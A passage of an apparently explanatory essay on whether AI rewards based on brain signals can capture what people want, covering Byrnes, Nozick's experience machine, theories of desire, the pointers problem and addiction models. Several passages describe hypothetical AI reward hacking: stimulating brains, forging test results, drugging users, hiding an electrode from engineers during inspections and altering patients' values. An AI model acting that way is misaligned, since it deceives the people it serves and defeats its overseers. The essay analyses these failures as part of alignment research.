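In their sketch, a neural network combines many signals into a reward that suits the user's request, and the user's satisfaction then adjusts the combination. For "improve my fitness", the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps. Silver said on a podcast that an AI which understood people's distress and happiness signals would change course when making paperclips began to upset them. This design is better than the one-line instruction, because a patient who hated the electrode could complain and the reward would change.

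Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, objects that the AI could raise each of these signals in ways the user would hate. It could attach the user's step counter to a paint shaker, or drug the user to make them sleep longer. If its reward depends on happiness signals, it could force people to give more of them, or modify people so that they do. Byrnes argues that using feedback to choose the combination of signals doesn't help if every available combination is dangerous, and that the AI could also force the user to give good feedback.

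If the code rewards whatever number the decoder outputs, the AI could feed the decoder an old recording of a happier patient, the hospital equivalent of the paint shaker. The real patient would get neither treatment nor stimulation.

Engineers who saw this would switch the AI off and correct the reward. Byrnes grants that this works today and will keep working for a while. It stops working when the AI plans well enough to get around the engineers, for instance by leaving the electrode off during inspections. Another option is to reward only short-term results, such as fitness over the next hour. Byrnes thinks this might prevent elaborate schemes but would give up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want. It also would not rule out the electrode, which works within seconds.

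Byrnes's argument is more convincing for very capable AI, because Silver and Sutton do not explain what would keep the user's feedback honest once the AI could control the user. But he supports his claim that all the combinations are dangerous only with examples and a challenge to write down a safe one, not with a proof.

An AI that learned from meals and visits long before it had an electrode might also keep valuing those instead of the signal, like people who avoid addictive drugs. Byrnes accepts that errors of this kind could by chance cancel out the flaws in the reward, but sees no reason to expect it. The premise that the AI will take the shortcut is therefore stronger for an AI that predicts the signal and picks the plan with the highest total than for one whose habits the signal has only helped to form.

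### Whether people want more than good experiences

Nozick's experience machine is the standard test of whether people would object to having their experiences produced by acting on their brains. Its user floats in a tank with electrodes on the brain and has the experience of writing a great novel or making a friend. In Nozick's 1989 version, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* quotes, the user stays in for life and forgets choosing to enter. Nozick expected most people to refuse. If they do, they seem to care about actually writing the novel as well as how it feels.

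They might also refuse because of "status quo bias", an irrational preference for things as they are. *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers, 2013) cites an experiment that gave students either a mug or a chocolate bar at random. Only about 10% swapped when offered the chance, although random assignment should have left many of them with the one they liked less.

Felipe De Brigard therefore reversed Nozick's question. He asked students to imagine learning that they had been in a machine all along and could choose to be unplugged. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, in one version their real life was not described, in another they were really in a maximum security prison, and in a third they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

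Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, tested the original question and then tried to write a fairer one about a stranger, Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and had nearly all his best experiences there. Participants say where Boris should spend the rest of his life, for his own good. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way. Weijers (2019), in *There’s No Place Like Home*, asked one group about entering a machine themselves and another to imagine that their family and friends had already entered their own.

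| Question | Share choosing reality |
|---|---|
| Nozick's original | 84% |
| Unplug, real life not described | 54% |
| Unplug and be in prison | 13% |
| Unplug and be rich in Monaco | 50% |
| Boris, happier in the machine | 45% |
| Boris, equally happy either way | 90% |
| Enter a machine, family and friends outside | 58% |
| Enter a machine, family and friends already in their own | 32% |

De Brigard's explanation is that many people want to keep the life they know. If they cared only about pleasure, nearly all of them would move to Monaco, and if they cared only about reality, they would unplug even to go to prison. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) still holds that such biases may account for the reluctance to plug in. But the groups were small, and the 13% who chose prison were three people out of 24. De Brigard also didn't ask them Nozick's original question, so the comparison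 with 84% is between different samples. Rowland also points out that a bias towards the familiar favours the machine when the machine is what people are used to.

Wanting to keep a familiar life need not be a bias, either. Another philosopher, Basil Smith, argued that people who leave the machine lose particular people and places, and that it is rational to hold on to them. The last two rows of the table fit his argument, because reality was much less appealing once family and friends had left it.

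Rowland's result is the most direct evidence that reality matters. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy criticises the survey because participants could not answer that the two lives were equally good. But Rowland asked them to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 who chose reality said it made no difference. A better criticism is that Boris would lose nothing by living in reality, so even someone who thought reality very unlikely to matter would choose it. The survey can't show how much pleasure people would give up for reality.

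This uncertainty only slightly weakens the argument about brain states. A goal about mental states gives no weight to anything else, so anyone who gives other things even a little weight disagrees with it. People also differ on whether they want the machine. Those who want it can ask for it, but an AI that maximised experience would also connect those who refuse.

Unlike Nozick's machine, the electrode leaves the patient's view of the world intact. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven asked people about a pill that does the same, and 53% were in favour, compared with 29% for a machine. But when K. Inglis described a future in which every sentient being is connected to a machine that gives a constant, heroin-like high, only 5.3% thought it worth aiming for. According to the encyclopedia, a question about everyone may bring in moral judgements that a question about oneself does not. The answers depend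 heavily on the description, and an AI can't learn from either survey what a particular patient wants.

### The hedonist's reply

A hedonist about well-being holds that only pleasure and pain make a life better or worse for the person living it. On this view, an AI that gives the patient a long life of intense pleasure has benefited them, even if they would have refused it. A refusal that comes from fear of change may deserve no more respect than the reluctance that makes people put off a dentist visit they would benefit from.

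This position is consistent, and the surveys do not refute it. Someone who holds it can accept that the patient does not want the electrode and deny that this makes the outcome bad for them. But the position supports stimulation only if the signal measures pleasure, and Berridge and Kringelbach doubt that the famous electrodes produced pleasure. It also covers only what is good for the patient. Some people who turned down Nozick's machine explained that they had responsibilities to others. Philosophers count that as breaking the rules of the thought experiment, but an AI in a real hospital has to consider the people who depend on the patient, such as the daughter in the corridor.

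Relying on hedonism also means the brain-based approach no longer avoids the need for a theory of the good life. An engineer who uses hedonism to defend the electrode has chosen a theory that most of the patients have not agreed to.

### Forbidding direct intervention

Engineers could forbid the AI to act directly on brains. In the illness example, this rules out the electrode, which is worth 40. The AI then chooses the next best option, the forgery, which is worth 9 and doesn't require acting directly on the patient's brain. Byrnes expects this pattern whenever designers add constraints one at a time, because the optimiser moves on to the nearest bad plan they haven't yet blocked.

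To stop this, the rule would have to define "directly". Morphine acts on the brain, and so does the stimulator that relieved the German patient's anxiety, yet patients ask for both. A visit from the daughter also changes the brain, through the eyes and ears. If the rule allows whatever the patient agrees to, it has to define agreement, which is difficult when the treatment affects the person who is agreeing, as when the German patient asked for more happiness while his stimulator was already running.

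The rule would also have to forbid deception, so it would have to define when a patient's belief that they are well is true. For that, the AI needs a description of the illness itself. The reward signal cannot provide one, because in the example it is 10 after either a successful cure or a successful forgery.

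## Finding what a brain state refers to in the world

Besides the reward signal, the patient's brain contains the thought "I am well", which is true after a cure but not after a forgery. An AI that knew which thought had raised the signal, and what would make that thought true, could aim for the cure. The 2019 commenter asked for this kind of translation, from "this signal is high" to "this person wants that outcome".

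### Valence belongs to thoughts

Byrnes argues in *Valence & Normativity* that good and bad only seem to be features of the things around us. In Byrnes's model, one part of the brain produces thoughts and another gives each thought a valence, here meaning a number that affects whether the thought stays in mind and leads to action. If the thought "I'm going to get up" has a positive valence, the person will probably get up. If its valence is negative, another thought replaces it, most likely one about staying in bed.

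When someone likes the moon, their brain has learned to raise the valence of thoughts that involve it. The moon itself seems cool to them because they get a good feeling whenever they think about it. Byrnes compares this to a refrigerator light, which seems to be always on because it is on whenever anyone looks.

This makes the signal hard to translate because people can think of the same outcome in many ways. In Byrnes's example, going to the gym is appealing when thought of as keeping a New Year's resolution and unappealing when thought of as going somewhere loud, cold and smelly. Suppose the patient should walk every day. "A walk that gets me home sooner" might have a valence of +4, and "a walk down that draughty corridor" a valence of −3. An AI could get either reading for the same walk by choosing which aspect of it to mention.

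Byrnes also thinks that only some valences are judgements about what to do. The valence of a plan or an imagined future is a snap judgement of whether to pursue it. The valence of a bare concept, such as capitalism, is a learned rule of thumb that makes plans involving the concept look better or worse, rather than a judgement about anything in particular. This complicates Sotala's proposal, in which the AI maps the feelings attached to a person's concepts. Warm feelings about "home" suggest that the patient will like plans that involve going home, but they don't show whether the patient wants to leave today.

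The AI also can't just add up the feelings attached to the parts of a thought. A patient who hates their tumour can love the thought "the tumour is gone". Byrnes used to describe a thought's valence as roughly a weighted sum over its parts. In June 2026, Byrnes revised the explanation of cases like this one, so that the sum applies only to the brain's learned guess at the valence, which inborn drives can override. Byrnes suspects that this kind of override lets people enjoy the thought of an enemy's defeat. Someone who looks forward to avoiding traffic may instead be picturing clear roads, or switching between anxiety and relief. Byrnes is unsure of the details, but in any case the AI has to understand the whole thought, including the word "gone".

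Byrnes notes that when an imagined future has a negative valence, people often stop thinking about it instead of trying to prevent it. A patient who dreads a second operation may avoid thinking about it, so the AI would have few readings about one of the outcomes that matter most to the patient.

### Desire as a link between thoughts and reward

The philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder offer a way to get from a signal in the brain to something outside it. Most philosophers who write about desire hold that to want something is to be disposed to act so as to get it. A standard counterexample is Warren Quinn's Radioman, who turns on every radio he comes across but gets no pleasure from it and can't say why he does it. He doesn't seem to want the radios on. Schroeder looked instead for the brain system that normally causes the actions, pleasures and thoughts that go with desire, and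 concluded that it is the dopamine reward system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives a definition that amounts to this:

A creature desires that *P* if it uses representations of *P* to drive reward-based learning.

A representation is a brain state that stands for something, and *P* is a state of affairs, such as the daughter being in the room. Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, retells Arpaly and Schroeder's example of Juan, an inexperienced dancer. He steps back as his partner approaches, and she smiles. If his brain responds to the smile with a positive learning signal, he wants her to smile. More exactly, he probably wants her approval for its own sake, and the smile is a sign of it.

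The desire is a lasting arrangement, so Juan has it even when he is asleep. Pober compares it to a light bulb wired to a switch, where the representation is the switch and the learning signal is the light.

On this theory, a person can want something outside the head even though the signal is inside it. If the patient's representation of the daughter's visit drives the signal, the patient wants the daughter to visit, not a burst of dopamine. An actor who impersonates her produces the same representation and the same signal, but the desire remains unsatisfied because the daughter isn't there. The forged test results likewise leave the desire for a cure unsatisfied because the patient hasn't been cured. The electrode raises the signal without bringing about the visit or the cure, so it satisfies neither desire. Worley's formula could not make these distinctions because it scored only what the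 person perceived.

The AI still has to find the right representation. The learning signal moves to the earliest sign of a reward, as it did from the lunch to the sound of the trolley. In a monkey experiment that Pober describes, the signal moved from apple juice to a blinking light, although the animals presumably still wanted juice and had no interest in lights. According to a review of Schroeder's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, his theory counts a representation as a desire for something for its own sake only if it can keep driving the signal even when it is no longer linked to other things. The AI could test this by sending round an empty lunch trolley for a few days. If the patient's response to the sound fades, the patient wanted the lunch, not the sound.

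Pober thinks that Arpaly and Schroeder chose the wrong part of the reward system to identify with desire. In one example, Marge finds the idea of frog legs disgusting, tries them to be polite, and loves them. In another, Homer's mouth waters at a Milky Way bar because he loved them as a child, but he bites into it and finds it far too sweet. Arpaly and Schroeder's theory seems to imply that Marge wanted frog legs all along and that Homer didn't want the Milky Way. They could reply that Marge wanted something like "food that tastes of chicken" and didn't know that frog legs qualified. Pober finds it more natural to say that Homer wanted the bar and Marge did not yet want the frog legs. He therefore identifies desires with what the reward system expects to be rewarding. His main argument is that a desire has to cause action before the person gets the thing, and the reward arrives afterwards.

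The timing argument is a convincing account of what makes people act, but it is less helpful for deciding what an AI should give them. If desires are for what people will find rewarding, the AI serves Marge frog legs even though she objects. If they are for what people expect to find rewarding, it gives Homer a bar that it knows he won't enjoy. Neither theory explains why a considerate host would instead offer Marge a bite and warn Homer.

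The review of Schroeder's book raises a different problem about the object of a desire. Schroeder holds that people want food only as a means to keeping blood sugar, salt and so on at the body's set points, which they want for its own sake. His reason is that the desire for food varies with appetite. The reviewer thinks it a stretch to claim that this balance is all a hungry child reaching for a roll wants for its own sake. An AI that accepted Schroeder's view could replace the patient's lunch with a glucose drip and conclude that it had given the patient what they wanted.

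Critics also object that the theory allows desires in a creature that by its nature cannot move or feel. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's description, the creature could want sunny days without feeling good about sunshine or bad about clouds, and without any urge to act on either. Schroeder replies that desire is a natural kind. People pick out desires by their usual effects, but science may discover that what causes those effects can exist without them. This reply has some appeal for a completely paralysed patient who shows no emotion, since such a patient may want a great deal, but it is harder to accept for a creature that never had any feelings. An engineer needs only the weaker claim that in humans the things that drive reward learning are usually things people want.

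Even the weaker claim depends on an account of what a brain state represents. Schroeder's view of the mind draws on the work of Fred Dretske, who tried to explain representation in physical terms. Without such an explanation, the AI can't use "the patient wants whatever this state represents" to work out what to aim for.

### Sugar, sweetness or calories

Dretske's approach belongs to a family of theories on which a thought is about dogs because dogs cause it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* illustrates the idea with a photograph of Judy, who has an identical twin, Trudy. The photograph looks equally like both sisters, but it is of Judy because she was in front of the camera.

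But a fox in poor light, LSD or a well-placed electrode can also cause the thought of a dog. If the thought means whatever causes it, then it means "dog, or fox in poor light, or electrode", and someone who takes a fox for a dog has made no mistake. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. In the hospital, the daughter and the actor both cause the thought "my daughter is here". If the thought means "my daughter or a good impostor", the actor gives the patient what the patient wants. The reward theory rules out the actor only if something else has already solved the disjunction problem.

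A thought also has a chain of causes. A dog reflects light, the light forms an image on the retina, and the image sets off activity in the brain. Causation alone doesn't easily explain why the thought is about the dog and not the image. The popular view that a thought is about whatever causes it under normal conditions doesn't settle this, because even in good light the image is there whenever the dog is. If the patient's thought were about the image, a realistic enough picture on a screen would satisfy the patient as well as a visit with the dog.

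Teleological theories add that what a state represents depends on the biological functions of the systems involved, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains. A heart both pumps and thumps, but its function is to pump, because pumping helped earlier animals survive. Similarly, if a brain state's function is to track one's child, the state is in error when an actor triggers it. Teleological theories are an improvement because they allow a brain state to be wrong.

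However, functions are often too vague to settle what a state is about. In the usual example, a frog snaps at a fly, and its brain state might represent a fly, food, or a small dark moving thing, since all three descriptions fit what its ancestors ate. PhilPapers' *teleological accounts of mental content* gives this as the main objection to the approach. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* lists more than a dozen attempts to deal with it and argues that the problem's importance is hard to exaggerate.

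The patient's pudding raises the same problem. Suppose a state in the patient's brain becomes active at the taste of pudding and drives the reward signal. For most of human history, ripe fruit supplied sugar, sweetness and calories together, so the state's function could be to track any of the three, even though modern cooking can separate them.

| What the AI provides | If the state represents sugar | If it represents sweetness | If it represents calories |
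|---|---|---|---|
| Jelly made with artificial sweetener | Fools the patient | Satisfies the desire | Fools the patient |
| Glucose through a drip | Satisfies the desire | Does nothing for it | Satisfies the desire |
| Cheese | Does nothing for it | Does nothing for it | Satisfies the desire |

Measuring the patient's response to each item would not show whether the state represents sweetness or sugar. If the state responds to the sweetener, it may be representing sweetness correctly, or it may represent sugar and be responding to the sweetener by mistake. The recordings would be identical in both cases. The AI could ask the patient, who might say "I just fancied something sweet", but then it would be relying on what the patient says.

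According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no theory of what a brain state refers to has won general agreement, and attempts to pick out the right causes repeatedly risk relying on the notion of meaning they were supposed to explain. Vagueness about what a brain state refers to did frogs little harm while nearly every small dark moving thing was edible. It matters more for an AI that looks for the easiest way to satisfy a description, because the easiest way will often satisfy one reading and not the others.

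### Translation and intention

The commenter described the AI's task as translation or communication "in the sense of Quine and Grice", two philosophers of language who worked on different parts of it. W. V. Quine argued that translation is indeterminate. Darmstadter, in *Indeterminacy of Translation and Indeterminacy of Belief*, explains this to mean that there are several equally legitimate systems of translation between any two languages. These systems translate some sentences in radically different ways, and one translation may even be true and the other false. The evidence rules out many systems, but Dolan (1967) calls its constraints "slack" because conflicting systems always remain that fit everything the speakers are disposed to say.

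In Quine's best-known example, a linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit" or "undetached part of a rabbit". Pointing won't settle it, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but would first have to translate "the same as". The speaker's answers can fit either meaning of "gavagai" if the linguist adjusts the translation of that phrase to match.

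Armstrong and Mindermann make a similar argument about behaviour, since different accounts of someone's values can fit the same behaviour if the accounts of their errors differ too. But Quine drew the stronger conclusion that there is no fact about which translation is right. Darmstadter notes that, if Quine is right, it is unclear what a speaker believes when they sincerely agree with a sentence that has two equally good but conflicting translations. What a patient wants would be unclear in the same way, if wanting depends on what a brain state represents.

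Much of this indeterminacy would be harmless in practice. A patient who asks for a pet rabbit gets the same animal whether the request refers to a rabbit or to a set of undetached rabbit parts. The AI only needs to distinguish between translations that lead to different actions, such as "sugar" and "sweetness". Brain recordings might rule out some of these translations because they provide evidence beyond behaviour, which was all Quine's linguist had. But the pudding example shows that two translations can still fit the same recordings.

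In Paul Grice's account, a speaker means something by an utterance if they intend it to affect an audience, and intend the audience's recognition of that intention to bring the effect about. A patient who says "it's cold in here" may intend the nurse to realise that the patient wants the window closed, and to close it for that reason. The nurse can respond correctly without considering every possible translation of "cold". If the nurse brings a blanket instead, the patient can explain that they wanted the window closed.

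Dopamine cells don't intend anyone to recognise anything, so their activity can have only what philosophers call natural meaning, the sense in which smoke means fire. Natural meaning can't be false. If there is smoke but no fire, the smoke did not mean fire. Likewise, when an actor sets off the signal, the signal doesn't in this sense mean, even falsely, that the daughter has come.

Grice's account also assumes that intentions are about things, such as closing the window, without explaining how they come to be about them. An AI therefore can't use it to find out what brain states refer to. The account works much better for an AI that talks with the patient, because the patient intends to be understood, but that AI learns from what the patient says rather than from the brain.

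### Two models of the same world

John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* states the difficulty without relying on a theory of language or the brain. Wentworth imagines an ideally rational person with a world model made of variables connected by cause and effect. A few of these are observations, such as the light reaching the eyes. Most are latent variables, which the person has to infer, such as trees, cars and other people's moods. The person chooses the action *a* that maximises

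E_person[*u*(*Z*) | do(*a*)].

*Z* stands for the latent variables, *u* is the person's utility function, and "do(*a*)" means that the person takes action *a*. E_person is the expected value under the person's own model.

The utility depends on *Z*, and so on things that, as far as anyone knows, exist only in the person's model. Yet people want those things to be true in the world, not just in their beliefs. Wentworth gives the example of someone who wants ghosts to actually be happy. If there are no ghosts, it is unclear what an AI should do for that person.

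An AI has its own model with its own variables, which can be called *Y*. To help, it needs a function *f* that turns its variables into the person's. It could then choose the action *b* that maximises

E_AI[*u*(*f*(*Y*)) | do(*b*)].

The pointers problem is to find out whether such an *f* exists, what it is, and what would make it the right one. If the AI uses the person's model instead, it inherits the person's false beliefs and makes worse predictions, but without *f*, the utility function has no inputs in the AI's own model.

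Some of the person's variables may have no match because they don't refer to anything real. Others may have a match that the person's observations could never determine, as with the position of every atom in a tree. People also care about some things they never think about. Wentworth points out that people value the happiness of strangers they will never meet or affect, so their choices can't reveal how much they value it. Brain signals can't reveal it either if valence belongs to thoughts, because there is no valence for a stranger who never enters anyone's thoughts. The AI would have to predict how the patient would feel on thinking about the stranger, which, as with the gym, depends on how the patient thinks about them.

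Wentworth also describes what happens if an AI skips the problem and learns from people's reactions to pictures of possible worlds. Suppose some of these worlds contain a genocide. People will rank a world low if its pictures show mass graves, but they won't notice the killing if the pictures leave it out. The AI may wrongly learn that people prefer genocides to go unreported.

### Wanting a friend to be happy

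Suppose the patient wants an old friend to be happy. The friend phones every Sunday, and the patient judges the friend's happiness by how cheerful the call is. In the patient's model, the friend has a 60% chance of being happy. A happy friend sounds cheerful 90% of the time, and an unhappy friend 40% of the time. After a cheerful call, the patient should therefore think that the chance of happiness is

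(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4) ≈ 77%.

After a gloomy call, the chance that the friend is happy is 20%. The AI can do nothing, coach the friend to sound cheerful on every call, or help the friend find company. Helping the friend find company raises the real chance of happiness to 80%. The patient doesn't know what the AI has done.

| Action | Real chance that the friend is happy | Patient's average estimate |
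|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 60% |
| Coach the friend to sound cheerful | 60% | 77% |
| Help the friend find company | 80% | 66% |

If the patient's reward signal follows the estimate, an AI that maximises the signal will coach the friend, while an AI that maximises the latent variable will find the friend some company. Telling the patient the truth would fix this example, because the estimates would then be 60% for coaching and 80% for company. But a patient can't keep track of everything a capable AI does.

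So far, the example assumes that the AI's model contains a variable for happiness. Suppose the model instead contains the friend's mood at each hour of the day and the friend's own verdict on how their life is going, both scored out of 10. The friend is thinking of taking in a grandchild, and the AI predicts that this would lower their average mood from 7 to 5 but raise their verdict from 5 to 8. The AI should discourage the friend if *f* matches "happy" to mood, but help them take in the grandchild if *f* matches it to the verdict.

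The patient may never have distinguished the two. A scan taken while the patient thinks "I want my friend to be happy" would show a good feeling about the thought, but not which of the AI's variables the thought is about, because the patient's model has only one variable for both. The AI should probably describe the two lives and ask, but the patient's answer would be partly a new decision about what happiness is, and it could depend on whether the AI mentioned the sleepless nights or the birthday parties.

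### Proposed ways to match the models

Wentworth thinks that at least some latent variables correspond to structures in the world. Trees are a repeated pattern, so examining one tree helps predict what others will be like. Even an alien or an AI with a very different world model could notice this. The natural abstraction hypothesis is that different learners will tend to arrive at the same high-level concepts because the same patterns are useful to all of them. If it holds for the things people care about, the AI will already have a variable close to each of people's own, and *f* will be simple.

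The hypothesis is plausible for trees and for people. It is less certain for conditions such as depression, which Abram Demski discusses in a 2021 follow-up, *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*. Many psychologists think the symptoms of depression cause one another, as when poor sleep leads to tiredness, tiredness to loneliness, and loneliness to more poor sleep, whereas people talk about depression as one hidden condition that causes many symptoms. An AI that modelled each link between symptoms might treat patients better without having a variable for depression, but it would then need some way to pursue the goal "cure my depression". Demski warns against giving it the goal of convincing the patient that the depression is gone, or making it use the patient's cruder model, which would waste what it has learned.

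Language models use the word "depression" fluently, so describing the goal in English and letting the AI find its own match may well work for ordinary requests. But an AI can have internal variables that match what people mean without having a goal about them. Engineers would still need to know which variables these are, or have some other way to connect the goal to them. A variable for what people would call depression could also be easy to confuse with one for depression itself, and the two differ when people are wrong about whether someone is depressed.

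Demski credits Wentworth with treating the two models as two languages and looking for the most faithful translation between them. Demski objects that there may be no good translation, in which case the AI should recognise this and fail gracefully instead of acting on the least bad one. The patient also has no obvious reason to want a faithful translation of a concept that may be confused.

Demski's alternative is to use people's own standards to judge which models are better. The AI would pursue their values using models that, according to their beliefs, track what they care about. A patient does not have to understand a model to trust it. Demski imagines a psychiatrist who also has a philosophy degree and a doctorate in psychology, and who has just won a Nobel prize for a theory of depression that led to better treatments. Most patients would trust this person's judgement of how depressed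 they are more than their own. Similarly, a patient could reasonably believe that the AI's estimate is close to the truth, even where it differs from their own. Demski stresses that the AI must not aim to match the patient's estimate, because it could do that by fooling the patient.

This is the most promising proposal because it allows the AI to know better than the patient without letting it redefine what the patient cares about. However, the AI cannot read the answer from a signal. The patient must have beliefs about which experts and methods are reliable, and the AI must learn both those beliefs and the patient's values.

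People's standards sometimes don't settle how they should revise their values when a belief behind them turns out to be false. Demski extends the ghost example to a community whose members try to please the ghosts of their ancestors, and who explain honesty, hard work and not murdering relatives in terms of the ghosts. If they learn that there are no ghosts, they might keep their other values and drop the explanation. They might instead drop everything they had justified by ghosts and keep only simple pleasures such as dancing, or try to work out which values they would have held anyway. An AI with a perfect model of their brains could predict which they would do, but they might not trust their own first reaction, and might want time and philosophical help before deciding.

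Demski also considers avoiding the match by having the AI follow whatever policy people expect to turn out well. The AI would not need a variable for depression if the patient expected its treatment plan to help. Wentworth's essay gives reasons to doubt that people can judge plans well enough. They can't work out all the effects of a powerful AI's actions, their models may be wrong, and some actions may not fit into their models at all. Someone in premodern times, for example, could hardly have formed an opinion about genetic engineering.

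A correct translation would still leave what Demski calls the hard problem of wireheading. An AI that serves people's values while still uncertain what they are may find it easier to change those values than to satisfy them. It could persuade the patient to care less about the friend, so that the Sunday calls would hardly matter to the patient. The AI would then have translated the patient's new wishes correctly without making the friend any happier.

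## Heroin and other cases where the signal and the person disagree

Because the AI controls the drug pump, it could change the patient's wishes without persuasion. Suppose it fills the pump with heroin. The reward signal rises, and within a few weeks the patient may want the next dose more than the friend's happiness. This is a heroin-type case, in which an intervention makes the brain signal high but the person, or their earlier or later self, rejects the outcome. People who argue about "the heroin case" often have different situations in mind.

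| Person | Brain signal | Behaviour | Earlier self | Later self |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses the drug | Would be high after a dose | Refuses | Refused too | Glad to have refused, if nobody drugs them |
| Addict who wants to stop | High for the drug and signs of it | Takes it but asks for help | Didn't want to become addicted | Glad to have stopped, if they manage it |
| Addict who endorses the drug | High | Takes it and defends it | Didn't want to become addicted | Still endorses it |
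| Injected by force | High after the injection | Avoids the drug before, seeks it after | Rejects the injection | Wants more |
| Grew up on the drug | High | Takes it | Wanted it | Still wants it |

The signal is high in every row, or would be after a dose, so we can't use it to tell these people apart. Strictly speaking, the person who grew up on the drug falls outside the definition, because no earlier or later self objects. Most people would still feel that something had gone wrong, but they couldn't explain why by pointing to what this person wants.

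An AI that maximised liking instead of wanting would protect the rats from the painful rod, but it might still choose heroin, at least for the early doses. The review *Progressing from Simple to Multidimensional Models Towards a Biopsychosocial Framework of Addiction* links liking to the brain's own opioids. In *Addiction from a Computational Perspective*, the neuroscientist A. David Redish (2021) points out that heroin acts on the same receptors as those opioids, and that activity there signals pleasure in mammals.

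### How a drug can break the signal

When lunch is as good as expected, the reward prediction error is zero and learning stops. In 2004, Redish, in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, proposed that some drugs prevent this by raising dopamine directly. If the brain treats dopamine as a prediction error, each dose will seem better than expected, however well the person knows what is coming. The model changes the usual formula for the error to

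δ = max{γᵈ[*r* + *V*(next)] − *V*(now) + *D*, *D*}.

Here *r* is the ordinary reward of the dose, *d* is the delay before it, and *D* is the extra dopamine that the drug causes by itself. The "max" means the error can never fall below *D*. Learning then works as before, by adding αδ to the learned value.

With a learning rate α of 0.1 and a drug term *D* of 0.5, each dose raises the learned value by at least 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, no matter how high it already is. Suppose lunch and a dose both have an ordinary reward of 1, with no delays or later rewards.

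| Times experienced | Learned value of lunch | Learned value of the drug |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 5.48 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 50.48 |

In this example, a dose is never better than lunch, and differs only in the dopamine that disrupts learning. But an AI that went by learned value would eventually rank one dose above 50 lunches. Inferring reward from the prediction error would fail too. After 100 doses, adding the prediction error of 0.5 to the learned value of 5.48 would give a reward of 5.98 for the next dose, but the true reward is still 1.

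The model also explains why addicts respond to prices and alternatives, but less than other people do. In Redish's simulations, raising the price reduced choices of the drug about half as steeply as choices of a natural reward, and the simulated agent could still choose a large enough alternative over the drug. This fits the partial success of treatments that pay people to stay off drugs. The model implies that such payments should work best early, before the drug's learned value has grown.

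Redish thought it highly unlikely that the value in a real brain grows without limit, because the body compensates for repeated doses. In another simulation, each dose made dopamine 1% less effective, so the values stayed finite, but the simulated addict behaved much as before. The essential claim is therefore that the drug's value ends up too high, which is already a problem for an AI that relies on that value.

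### Tests of the model

The clearest test uses an effect called blocking. If an animal has learned that a light means food, and an experimenter then adds a tone to the light, the animal learns almost nothing about the tone. The light already predicts the food, so there is no error to learn from. If the reward is instead a drug that always produces an error, the animal should learn about the tone as well. In the example above, the tone would gain at least 0.05 on every trial.

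When Panlilio and colleagues tried this with a drug reward in 2007, the animals showed blocking, just as they do with food. A 2010 experiment by Marks and colleagues also contradicted the model. Rats learned to press two levers for equal doses of cocaine. The experimenters then removed one lever and reduced the dose from the other. According to the model, the remaining lever should have kept gaining value, because even a small dose adds dopamine. Instead, the rats pressed it less, as if the dose was smaller than they expected.

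Later evidence fit the model better. Redish describes a 2014 experiment by Jaffe and colleagues that tested rats with food and with nicotine. All the rats showed blocking for food, and most showed it for nicotine. The rats that responded most strongly to nicotine did not, and they learned about the added cue as the model predicts. Only a minority of people and animals that take drugs lose control of their use, so an average over all the animals could hide the ones that resemble addicts. This explanation makes the theory harder to refute, since its defenders can blame a negative result on having too few vulnerable animals. But the normal result with food suggests that the rats that didn't show blocking for nicotine had no general problem with blocking.

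In a more direct test, Lehmann, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized cue reactivity in rat dopamine neurons after opioids*, recorded individual dopamine cells while rats heard one tone that predicted sugar water, another that predicted an injection of the opioid remifentanil, and a third that predicted nothing. The 2004 model predicts that the response to the drug tone will grow larger than the response to the sugar tone, but they found no significant difference in 21 dopamine cells. Yet the rats worked longer for the drug than for the sugar water when the effort required kept rising. A second experiment, which compared water with water plus remifentanil, also found similar responses to the two cues.

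The dopamine cells of rats that had received the opioid also fired more at rest than those of drug-free rats, and responded more strongly to sugar, to the tone that predicted it, and even to the tone that predicted nothing. If people's brains react similarly, an AI that maximised these responses might give the patient opioids to strengthen their brain's response to signs that lunch is coming. An AI that compared responses to the drug and sugar tones would conclude that the rats valued the two rewards about equally, although how hard they worked for each suggested otherwise. The study is strong evidence against a runaway response specific to the drug, though it may have missed one in a vulnerable minority of rats.

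Redish now regards addiction as a symptom with several possible causes, of which an inflated learned value is only one. A drug can also shift the body's set points, so that the person needs it to feel normal. Habits can take over from planning. A teenager may smoke because of a false belief that it looks cool, which is a planning mistake. *Rethinking computational models of addiction* suggests that the usual models may not match people's experience of addiction. An engineer therefore cannot repair the signal by subtracting one drug term *D*. The teenager's signal may be working properly, and the AI would have to correct the belief instead.

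### The addict who wants to stop

An AI that relies on behaviour instead of the signal also gets conflicting evidence. Rats will press a lever more times for cocaine than for the sweetener saccharin, which suggests they value cocaine more. But when Serge Ahmed's laboratory let the same rats choose between the two, they reliably took the saccharin. Redish thinks the lever-pressing task probably engages habits and the choice engages planning, and that the two systems value cocaine differently. A later study found that some rats chose cocaine even when saccharin was available, and that these rats would also endure an electric shock to reach the cocaine.

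People can change their minds about a drug simply because the moment of choice gets closer. People and other animals discount delayed rewards roughly according to

present value = *r* / (1 + *kd*),

where *d* is the delay and *k* is how steeply the person discounts. Suppose a dose on Friday evening is worth 5 to the patient. The daughter's visit on Saturday evening is worth 8, but the patient will sleep through it after taking the dose. If *k* is 1 per day, the values are as follows.

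| When the patient considers it | Dose on Friday | Visit on Saturday | Preference |
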